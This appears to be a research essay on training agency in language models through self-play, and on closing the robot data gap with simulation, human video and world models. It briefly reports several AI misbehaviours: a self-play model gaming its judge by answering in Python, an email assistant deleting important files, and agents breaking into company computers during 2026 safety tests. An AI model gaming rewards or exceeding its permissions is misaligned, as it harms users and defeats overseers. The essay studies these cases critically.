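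Even an exact model of the rules may not be enough if there are too many possible moves. When DeepSeek developed R1, it tried a search like AlphaZero's on the model's written reasoning, where the rules are trivial because each step only adds text. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that there were far more possible continuations than in chess, and that it was hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. It trained R1 with ordinary RL instead.

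That choice also shows the limits of the argument. The lack of good models of most real tasks explains why AlphaZero's method did not spread to them, but agents may not need that method. Language models have become much better at long tasks without an explicit tree search. Similarly, someone booking a trip considers two or three plans rather than simulating 800 futures, and she knows enough about hotels to read the cancellation policy before she pays.

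## Self-play for language models and what carries over

AlphaZero always had a well-matched opponent because it played against itself. Language models can practise this way too, but skill at a game like tic-tac-toe is of little use unless the practice also improves other skills. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether it does, using games, programming puzzles that a model sets itself, and bugs that a model plants in real software and then repairs. In each case, the model that learns also supplies the challenge, so the challenge changes as the model does. In most synthetic environments, by contrast, a separate model writes the tasks in advance.

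### Games against a copy

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker), and a negotiation over resources. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter base model, meaning it had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

One network plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is. On each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes the winner's reasoning and moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

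The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. The researchers therefore keep a running average b of recent rewards for each side of each game, and weight each attempt by

A = R − b

If the first player has lately averaged 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

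With the correction, 400 updates raised the model's average on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. None of these tests involves a game. A copy of the base model reached 39.7 per cent when it was trained instead to imitate 25,000 game trajectories from a model eight times its size.

The gain depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 10.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gained only 2.0, and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained 1.4. So the games may partly have taught the base models what ordinary post-training would have taught them.

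The game results support the same conclusion. Before self-play, the base model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 17.5 per cent of tic-tac-toe games, fewer than a player making random moves would win. After self-play it won 54.3 per cent. In three games it had not practised, its average win rate rose from 19 to 72 per cent, but an instruction-tuned model without self-play won 66 per cent. In one of the three, a dice game, the win rate rose from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent. A change that large in a game of luck probably means the model had learned to give valid answers.

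### Why a fixed opponent worked less well

The researchers also trained the model against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves. The model improved at first and then levelled off when the opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite or Mistral Small 3.

Early in training, a model learns very little from a strong fixed opponent. After 16 updates the model was winning no games against Gemini, and if every attempt ends in the same loss, A soon falls to zero. But this can't explain why progress stopped later, because by update 384 the model was winning 62.5 per cent of its games. At that rate, each result carries about 0.95 bits of information, close to the maximum of one.

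Liu and colleagues think that by then the model was exploiting weaknesses in Gemini's play. A fixed opponent repeats its mistakes, so a model can keep winning by learning only to exploit them. In self-play, both players share a network, so when training reinforces a trick that works, the opponent soon learns it too.

They also report that the self-play model always won about 51 per cent of its games against its own version from 16 updates earlier, which they take as a sign that the games stayed challenging as it improved. But a model that had stopped learning would also win about half of those games, so the continued rise in its reasoning test scores is better evidence that it kept learning.

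### Puzzles with a program as judge

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own problems, with the programming language Python as the judge.

Suppose the model proposes the input 3, 5, 8 and a program that reverses a list and then adds the first two numbers. Python runs the program and gets 13. The system can hide the output and ask the model to predict it, or hide the input and ask for any list that gives 13. It can also hide the program, show the model several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and ask it to write a program that also works on inputs it hasn't seen. The system rejects proposed programs that crash, use risky packages or give different answers on two runs.

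The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For proposing a puzzle, it earns

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed. A puzzle that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This reward does the job of AlphaZero's equally strong opponent. The process began from a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives.

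The researchers tested the trained models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model, improved from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent in programming and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent in mathematics. Larger models gained more, with overall scores rising 5.7 points at three billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with six models trained by RL on programming problems from curated datasets, which gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The comparison is a little unfair because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the same programming model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

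Self-play raised the general-purpose 7B model's mathematics score from 27.5 to 38.4. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scores 37.0, so self-play achieved about as much as the company's ordinary post-training. That is impressive for a method that uses no human-written problems, but it doesn't put the model beyond what was already possible.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

Unlike solving a Python puzzle, which takes a single answer, repairing a large program takes many steps, in which the agent reads files, runs tests and reacts to the results. Wei, Sun and colleagues developed a form of self-play for this work in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). They started with a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter programming model from before its RL stage and gave it real software projects installed in isolated environments.

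The model first plants a bug in a software project. It explores the project and works out how to run its tests, then writes one change that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. A program checks that the tests originally passed, that enough of them fail once the bug is in place, and that each altered file contributes to the bug.

The same model then has to repair the project. The system deletes the project's history so the model can't look up the original code, and shows the model the missing tests as a description of what the code should do. After the model submits a repair, the system restores the original tests. The reward is 1 if all of them pass and −1 if any fails. A failed repair can become a new bug for another attempt.

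The saboteur's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a bug that the model always or never repairs. For other bugs, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed, so a bug repaired once in eight attempts earns 0.775. The scheme works because code is easier to break than to fix, and because the original code guarantees that a solution exists.

Self-play training raised the model's success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Both tests give the model a written description of each problem, which it never had in self-play. Throughout training, it also did better than a model that practised on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests prepared by people.

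A model that only planted bugs got worse at repairing them, and one that only repaired bugs left over from earlier self-play did less well than one that did both. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the model for planting any valid bug, instead of grading the reward by difficulty, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the model too little information about what makes a bug hard. The benefit seems to have come from a steady supply of new bugs rather than from precisely matching their difficulty to the model.

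### Do games teach reasoning or tricks?

Liu and colleagues believe that games teach habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. The model used both habits in games and in mathematics, but it may not have learned them from the games.

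Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, object that a reward for winning can't distinguish a general method from a rule such as "King beats Queen". When they reran SPIRAL's training on the same base model, the model's score on AMC-23, a set of 40 mathematics competition problems, fell from 50 to 45 per cent. In the original paper, it had risen from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent. The fall in the rerun amounts to only two problems, but the result suggests that the benefit is hard to reproduce.

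Their correction changes the weight of each attempt to

A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where GPT-4 supplies both scores. φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens during the game. A player who wins by listing the cases and comparing their expected values keeps the full reward, whereas one who wins by a rule of thumb about cards gets little. With this change the model scored 60 per cent on AMC-23 and doubled its score on another competition, AIME 2024, from 10 to 20 per cent, or three more problems out of 30.

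In lost games, the formula's first term has the odd side effect of discouraging abstract reasoning more than it discourages rules of thumb. A is normally negative in these games, so a high φ preserves the whole penalty and a φ of zero removes it. The method also relies on GPT-4 to assess the quality of reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4 rather than from the games.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked inside models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on tic-tac-toe. They used RL without self-play, rewarding moves that an exhaustive search had identified as best. The best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when they drew the board with characters instead of describing it in words. On rotated or mirrored boards, models chose the corresponding move only about 57 per cent of the time, so they had hardly learned that the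 boards were equivalent.

Before RL began, classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could already identify whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. RL made the game's progress more prominent in the activations but did not make threats or symmetries any easier to detect. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models got better at using information already in the prompt. However, they measured activations only at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed concepts that the model works out while writing its reasoning. The results show that a model can become good at tic-tac-toe without learning much that is general, which supports Feng and colleagues' objection, but they don't explain why SPIRAL's models improved at mathematics.

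### Games compared with other training data

SPIRAL's three games may be too few. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 26 more, bringing the total to 29 families of games. To catch faulty rules, the researchers had a second model write its own version of each game from the description. They rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. This check is stricter than having one model write both a task and its solution.

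Before any self-play training, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself. They trained another copy of the base model on the same number of tokens from the larger model's solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating other reasoning | After imitating play in the 29 families | After self-play as well |
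|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Game data did slightly better than other reasoning data for three of the four models and clearly worse for Mistral-Nemo. Self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points, much less than imitation added.

The larger model's reasoning seems to have mattered more than its moves. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the game data, leaving only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8, far below its starting score. About 1,000 trajectories from all 29 families were enough for nearly all the benefit. Variety also helped, since going from four families to 23 with the same number of trajectories raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

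*GlyphBench*, by Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), compares games with other subjects as training material for RL rather than imitation. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 single-player tasks, such as mazes and arcade games, that show the world as a grid of text symbols, and trained other copies on 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems. All the models then answered 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles.

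The original model got 56.0 per cent right. Training on programming raised this to 59.0, mathematics to 62.3 and games to 63.5. The lead of games over mathematics is small but probably not due to the choice of questions, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.4 to 2.0 points. That interval doesn't account for chance variation between training runs. On problems from mathematics competitions, training on games made almost no difference, with 78.6 per cent right before and 78.4 after.

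### How far the improvement reached

These results get harder to interpret as the tests move further from the training.

| What improved | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The games practised | Creus Castanyer and colleagues: average score on new instances rose from 0.01 to 0.32, out of 1 | Single-player RL, not self-play |
| Other games | Liu and colleagues: win rate in three unfamiliar games rose from 19 to 72% | An instruction-tuned model won 66% without this practice |
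| Mathematics and reasoning tests | Zhao and colleagues: up to 22.8 points in mathematics, for the 14-billion-parameter model | Other self-play experiments found much smaller gains for models that had already had post-training |
| Multi-step action in software | Wei and colleagues: 10.4 and 7.8 points on software repair | The model had practised software repair |

The 2023 argument concerns the last row, for which there is little evidence. Bug-planting clearly trains agency, because the agent has to investigate, act and respond to what happens. But the agent is trained and tested on the same kind of work, with the same kinds of tools. The results show that self-play can replace human-written tasks within programming, but not that the agent would be any better at tasks outside programming, such as booking a trip.

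GlyphBench also tested transfer from games to a more distant task, software repair, and found no benefit. The model's success rate fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and rose from 8.0 to 8.9 per cent on 576 problems from SWE-Bench Pro. Both changes could be due to chance. The model was small and bad at software repair to begin with, so a stronger one might have had more to transfer.

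There is some evidence in the other direction. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues in which RL on the puzzle games Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's performance in WebShop, a simulated online shop. That study also used ordinary RL rather than self-play. For unfamiliar tools, results from synthetic environments are stronger than any from these self-play experiments.

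One reason may be that self-play supplies tasks but not the environment to do them in. SPIRAL needed a game engine, Absolute Zero needed Python, and Wei and colleagues needed real projects with human-written tests. A travel assistant could perhaps practise in a similar way, with one copy damaging a valid itinerary, for example by cancelling a train, and another having to repair it within the budget. But somebody would first have to build a replica of the booking sites, including fares that change while the agent is deciding.

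### When the judge is weak or the tasks are dull

Many requests have answers that can't be checked by running tests or seeing who won a game. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write instructions for itself and then follow them, while a separate model scored the answers. In its instruction-writing role, the model received a higher reward when the answers scored badly. After 1,000 rounds, its instructions included a request for a working submarine that would dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank.

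The model could train without human instructions, but how well it learned was limited by the models that scored it. In some runs the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With one of the scoring models, the answering side learned to reply to most requests in Python, even when that was unhelpful, because those replies got high scores. The researchers fixed this by adding a second score, for quality, from the original version of the model. The result was then about as good as RL on an existing set of instructions, with win rates against the original model of 40.6 and 40.9 per cent, where 33 per cent would mean no improvement because ties were possible.

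A reliable judge doesn't guarantee useful tasks. When Wei and colleagues asked their model to introduce bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. These passed every check, but the model learned little from them. Telling the model to delete large pieces of code worked better, and combining these deletions with reversals of changes from the project's history worked best. People had written those earlier changes, so some of the variety still came from human work.

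### What pretraining had already supplied

All of these models learned from human text before self-play, so the dispute over whether RL adds abilities or brings out existing ones applies to self-play too. Models that had already had post-training gained little, and a thousand trajectories were enough in GameSmith. Both results suggest that much of the improvement came from abilities the models already had.

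Wei and colleagues make a related criticism of self-play without outside data. They argue that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python but would never learn what real software projects contain. They therefore ground their own method in existing code.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed pretraining altogether and started with two networks that had random weights. One writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the other learns to predict the bytes that the programs print. The first network earns a reward when its output pushes the second network's parameters in the direction they have already been moving, which favours programs that build on what the second network has learned. Rewarding output for being hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are very hard to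 predict but teach the second network nothing.

The second network got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and music, although it never trained on any of them. It also improved faster than a network trained on randomly chosen programs. Given a few examples in its input, it could work out how to reverse a string almost every time. So self-play can teach some general structure with no human data, at least in networks with fewer than 25 million parameters.

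But it taught the network prediction, and the researchers did not test whether the network could act. They also distinguish structure that many kinds of data share from facts about a particular world, which a model can learn only from data about that world or contact with it. For example, a travel assistant could not learn from practice on self-written programs that some hotel rooms are non-refundable.

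## Carrying skills over to robots and the physical world

The 2023 commenter's suggestion that agency needs slow training in the real world fits robots better than any other kind of agent. A developer can run a thousand copies of a simulated shop on a few computers, but a thousand robots need workbenches and people to pick up dropped objects. The internet also contains little of what a robot has to learn. For example, a video of someone folding a towel doesn't record how hard she gripped it.

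### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates the size of this shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar answer. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 90,000 years to read them.

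Goldberg writes that the largest reported robot dataset contains about one year of data. Many operators working in parallel collected it in under a year through teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a general-purpose robot as ChatGPT had.

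This comparison is a poor forecast, partly because the rate of data collection is rising quickly. Hindustan Times' *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reports that China has 53 centres for collecting robot data, with 34 more planned or under construction. The one in Wuhan uses up to 100 robots. If all 87 centres ran 100 robots for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would record about 2,000 years of data annually and close the gap in 50 years. But Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, writes that only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up being useful, in part because operators often can't feel what the robot is touching.

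It is also unclear how much data a robot needs. GPT-3 could already do a wide range of tasks after training on about 300 billion tokens, which would take a person 1,800 years to read. At a panel reported in Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, a co-founder of a robotics company, said many of the industry's targets for hours of data are converted from language models' token counts, so nobody can verify or refute them. He thinks a robot may learn almost nothing from driving 100 kilometres along an empty road, while a single plastic bag at a busy market crossing may reveal that its camera and laser sensor give conflicting readings of soft obstacles.

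To avoid a 100,000-year wait, Goldberg wants companies to combine machine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data as they do it. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, but all of it comes from a narrow range of work. In Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, the robotics executive Deepak Pathak describes a chicken-and-egg problem for more general robots, in which a robot has to be useful before anyone will deploy it but probably needs a lot of data to become useful.

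The estimate's most doubtful assumption is that a robot has to learn everything from robot data. Researchers have found several partial substitutes.

### Practising in a simulator with random physics

No simulator reproduces friction, weight and the give of a rubber fingertip exactly. Developers can work around this by varying the physics at random during training. The quantity to maximise becomes

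J = E over ξ of E[R(τ)], where ξ is one random setting of the simulator

Each ξ sets properties such as friction, mass, motor strength and lighting. The policy can't rely on any particular value, so it has to work across the whole range. If the real values fall within that range, the policy should work on the real robot too. A network with memory can also estimate how slippery an object is from the robot's first few movements and adjust.

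OpenAI used this method in 2018 to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested positions, after about 100 years of simulated practice. The real hand reached a median of 13 positions in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A network trained without the random variations reached a median of zero. In 2019 the hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. It finished only 20 per cent of the hardest scrambles, and a conventional program decided which faces to turn.

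Simulated practice has since become the standard way to teach humanoid robots to walk. It works less well for handling objects, because contact is hard to model. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. RL also needs occasional successes to reinforce. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot couldn't learn to hammer a nail when rewarded only for finishing. It learned in 50 hours with extra rewards for intermediate steps, and in about six hours with 25 human demonstrations.

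*MolmoB0T* (2026) presents MolmoBot, a model that learned to handle objects entirely from simulated demonstrations. Scripted planners produced 1.7 million of them in simulated homes with random friction, lighting, textures and camera positions. The planners sometimes failed to grasp an object and tried again, and the researchers gave these retries extra weight in training so the model would learn to recover from failed grasps. In tests of picking up and placing objects in four real settings it had never seen, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 trials, compared with 39.2 per cent for π0.5, a leading model trained on over 10,000 hours of real robot data.

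The researchers attribute the difference to their data. They also trained a network with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the simulated demonstrations, and it reached 46.5 per cent. That was much better than π0, so the data helped. But MolmoBot learned from the same simulations and did 33 points better, so the choice of network mattered too.

The result also covers only fairly easy physics. The researchers left out cloth, rope, food and tight-fitting parts, which simulators model poorly. A specialised version tried the harder task of pulling open real doors. It grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although faulty hardware was partly to blame.

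### Vision-language-action models

In July 2023, four months after the commenter's post, Google announced RT-2, which Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. Google took a model already trained on images and text from the web and trained it to produce robot movements. Google DeepMind reported that RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, RT-1. Such systems, called vision-language-action models, use imitation learning, but they can learn what objects such as mugs are from web data instead of robot data.

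Physical Intelligence, the American company that developed π0.5, has taken this approach further in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and added a smaller network that turns the model's output into movements. Given recent camera images and an instruction, the combined model predicts the robot's next 50 movements, usually one second's worth. In training, each recording also comes with a set of labels.

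The labels give the speed of each recording, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. They let the researchers train on clumsy and failed demonstrations as well as good ones. Without labels, a model that imitates such a mixture tends to reproduce average work. With labels, it can learn what both good and bad work look like, and the prompt can then specify quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while models trained without them could get worse.

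π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks from its training data. For new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them, the rate is 60 to 80 per cent. Ai and colleagues also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, with sequences of three to six instructions, and it followed them much more reliably than the company's earlier models.

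The best evidence of transfer between robots comes from folding shirts. The researchers collected their folding data mostly on small, light arms, then tested π0.7 on a pair of large industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. It folded the shirt in 80 per cent of attempts, and ten expert operators who were also new to folding on those arms managed 80.6 per cent. The model also adapted its movements to the new arms. People operating the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table, but on the large arms π0.7 gripped the fabric from directly above, which suited them better.

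Evidence about new tasks is harder to interpret. The company's main example is putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. π0.7 failed when simply told to do this, but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained a second model to give similar instructions, and the robot could do such tasks without a person coaching it. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the training data included video of another robot opening an air fryer and placing a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't easily tell how new a task is. In one controlled comparison, they found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

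### What robots learn from human video

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot could learn something that only people had demonstrated. They recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists, and tracked their hand positions. They trained π0.5 on these recordings as if the person were another kind of robot, alongside real robot data for similar tasks.

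In one test, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, but only the human recordings showed how to sort them by colour. A model trained on the robot data alone placed eggs more or less at random and got 57 per cent right. Adding the human recordings raised this to 78 per cent.

| What was new to the robot | Task | Without human recordings | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home | Tidying a spice rack | 32% | 71% |
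| The home | Tidying a dresser | 25% | 50% |
| The objects | Clearing a table | 53% | 63% |
| The task | Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The results for new homes are less general than they look, because people made the recordings in the same home where researchers later tested the robot. Testing π0.7 in unseen kitchens is a stricter test of how well a robot handles a new room.

The human recordings helped only when the model had already learned from varied robot data. They brought no benefit when the model had no robot pretraining, or had pretraining with only a quarter of the variety. With more variety, the model's internal representations of people and robots began to overlap, which may be why it could apply what it learned from one to the other.

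In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) started with far more human video. They trained a model to predict hand movements in 20,854 hours of recordings from head-mounted cameras, then trained it on 50 hours of closely matched human recordings and four hours of robot data. Finally, they trained it on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each of five difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and drawing liquid into a syringe. The model's average success rate was 54 per cent higher than without the human data. The error in predicting hand movements fell by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the video, and models with lower errors did better on the real robot.

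The two experiments' results are compatible because they tested different things. Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot could do tasks that only people had demonstrated, and Zheng and colleagues tested whether human video made robot demonstrations of the same task more effective. Neither used ordinary YouTube videos. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact finger movements from a flat image is still very hard.

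### Planning with a learned world model

A robot can also learn from video how scenes change, without learning anybody's movements. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a model that learned from over a million hours of internet video with no information about actions. An encoder turns each image into a compact representation, and the model learns to predict the representations of missing parts of the video instead of every pixel.

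The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, P, which predicts how a robot's movements change the representation. To reach a goal shown in a photograph, the robot looks for a short series of movements that minimises

‖P(z_now, a₁, …, a_k) − z_goal‖

The robot carries out the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan. Frequent replanning limits the damage from errors in the model's predictions. Like MuZero, the method searches through predicted futures, but it compares them with a goal image instead of using a learned forecast of reward.

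Meta tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, and reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds. A person also had to supply photographs of the intermediate goals, so the robot was mostly working out how to move rather than what to do next.

π0.7 uses a world model differently, to draw the goal. A separate image generator, pretrained on web data, takes the current camera view and an instruction such as "open the fridge door" and produces a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. π0.7 then only has to find movements that lead from one image to the other. Like labelling the Minecraft videos, this is much easier than choosing actions without seeing what follows.

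The generated images helped most when an instruction went against the training data. That data often showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse, and the robot could move food from the microwave to the fridge only with the help of the images. A model that had learned to predict images from the web thus directly improved this robot's ability to act.

A single world model can also learn from both human and robot video. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer via Co-Constructed Shared Latent Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier methods copy a person's movements or goals but don't model how an action changes the task. The model it proposes learns to recognise when different movements have the same effect, such as when a human hand and a metal gripper lift the same lid in different ways.

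### From computer games to robot arms

Recordings of computer use are even easier to collect. For *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 14 people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games in a month, while 50 people at 13 institutions needed a year to collect a robot dataset of similar length. Choi and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on 259 hours of the game recordings and then on robot demonstrations. They trained a second version on a further 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay, with the players' actions inferred automatically.

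| Test | No game data | Recorded play | Recorded play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: handling objects, simulated | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World: handling objects, simulated | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS: navigation, simulated | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Moving a cube with a real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Nearly all the gain on LIBERO came from its long tasks, where success rose from 54.2 to 93.6 per cent. On the three shorter sets, it rose by less than three points on average. Games may therefore have taught the model something about carrying out a sequence of steps, even though pressing keys is very different from moving an arm. The YouTube data made the model worse at LIBERO and better at navigation. Choi and colleagues think this is because learning to handle objects requires precise labels, while learning to navigate benefits more from the quantity and variety of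 data.

They conclude that skills from games transfer to real physical tasks, but the evidence is weak. The only test on a real robot had 30 trials per model, so the rise from 70 to 80 per cent was only three more successes, which could easily be chance. A follow-up, *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026), tested its robots only in simulation.

### What practice on real robots adds

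These substitutes can produce a robot that succeeds most of the time, but most jobs need more than that. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) write in *EXPO-FT* that pretrained policies consistently fall short of the reliability real use requires, and they use RL on the robot to raise it.

Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that practice more than doubled robots' successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failure rate. The robots practised making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, with people sometimes correcting them, and the company trained a specialised model for each task on the results.

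π0.7 matched these specialists without any practice of its own, which might suggest that imitation is enough. But its training data included recordings of the specialists' practice, along with many other attempts by earlier models. When Ai and colleagues left out the robots' own attempts, the model did worse on every task they tested. So one robot's practice can become another's demonstration, and a company has to pay for the slow part only once.

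Retraining a model with billions of parameters after every few attempts would be impractical. Dong and colleagues instead add a small network that edits the movements of a large pretrained policy, and use RL to find the edits that work. Their robot learned to thread a string of lights along a route and plug it in, pot a pool ball, and put a flower into a wine bottle. All three tasks need precision that a few successful demonstrations may not convey.

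The small network can also make up for the large model's slowness. By the time a large model has chosen a movement, the camera image it used is out of date. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), the small network receives the latest image and corrects the movement just before the robot makes it.

A robot may be able to learn from practice without retraining. *VLRLA* (2026) gives a model its earlier attempts and their rewards as input, much as a chatbot can refer to earlier messages. The robot then improves from one attempt to the next, including on some tasks it wasn't trained on. If this works widely, a robot could adapt to a new kitchen in a few tries.

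Most customers still have to supply their own data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a service that lets customers upload recordings from their robots and fine-tune the company's model for their application. The company says its latest model needs less of this data than earlier ones.

Even checking that a robot is reliable takes a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs to see about 300 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes five minutes, the test takes 25 hours for one task in one room.

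### Does agency need a body?

Some people think that slow physical experience is necessary for any agency, including the kind an office assistant needs. David Mumford, a mathematician who has also worked on computer vision, argues for a version of this view in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026). He writes that LLMs have no senses and have read about so many imaginary worlds that they don't understand what the phrase "real world" means.

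Mumford's main evidence is that agency develops slowly in people. A baby first learns to coordinate its hands and eyes. At around four or five, a child begins to understand that others have their own thoughts, and starts to remember past events and imagine future ones. The ability to make complex plans matures only in adolescence. Over the same years, the brain insulates the long fibres that connect its sensory areas to the frontal lobe, which handles planning. Mumford compares an LLM to the back of the brain, without the frontal lobe. He proposes connecting one LLM to many separate agents, each of which would learn its job as an apprentice, from its own mistakes and from the people it works with.

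Mumford's own examples show that software agents already act on the world without bodies. An assistant called OpenClaw answered its users' emails and sometimes deleted important files. Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine, and after an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claude ordered a whole supply and lost its money when the cubes didn't sell. These agents acted badly, but their actions had real effects, so a company's files and bank account are as much an environment as a kitchen is.

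It isn't clear that a body would have prevented these failures either. Claude needed to know that one joking request isn't evidence of demand, and it could have learned that from a few weeks of sales figures. The comparison with childhood is also weaker than it seems. People take 20 years to mature partly because their brains are still growing, and a neural network doesn't have to wait for that.

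Capable software agents appeared before capable robots, the opposite of what we would expect if physical experience had to come first. By early 2026, agents were completing software tasks that take people half a day, while an unfamiliar robot controlled by π0.7 was folding shirts successfully four times out of five. Mumford underestimated robots when he wrote a month later that they had not yet managed to fold clothes. Robots have also improved by starting from models that learned from the web, so in these experiments skills have mostly transferred from text and images to robots.

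Mumford's point about apprenticeship applies even to an agent without a body, and it is harder to answer. A new assistant has to learn which colleagues want to be consulted and which hate being interrupted, and no web page or simulator contains that information. Arvind Narayanan makes a similar argument about learning inside real organisations. An agent can get this experience through email, but only as fast as its colleagues reply.

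## What the gap means for safety

If every agent had to learn its job slowly from its colleagues, people would have time to notice and correct its bad habits. The 2023 commenter worried that somebody might instead find a cheap way to train agency when models already know more than any person. Some people have concluded that the first agents will be extremely powerful, and others that developers should keep strong predictors and never turn them into agents. Events since 2023 have tested much of this reasoning. In 2026, agents broke into real companies' computers during safety tests.

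### The forecast that the first agents would be few

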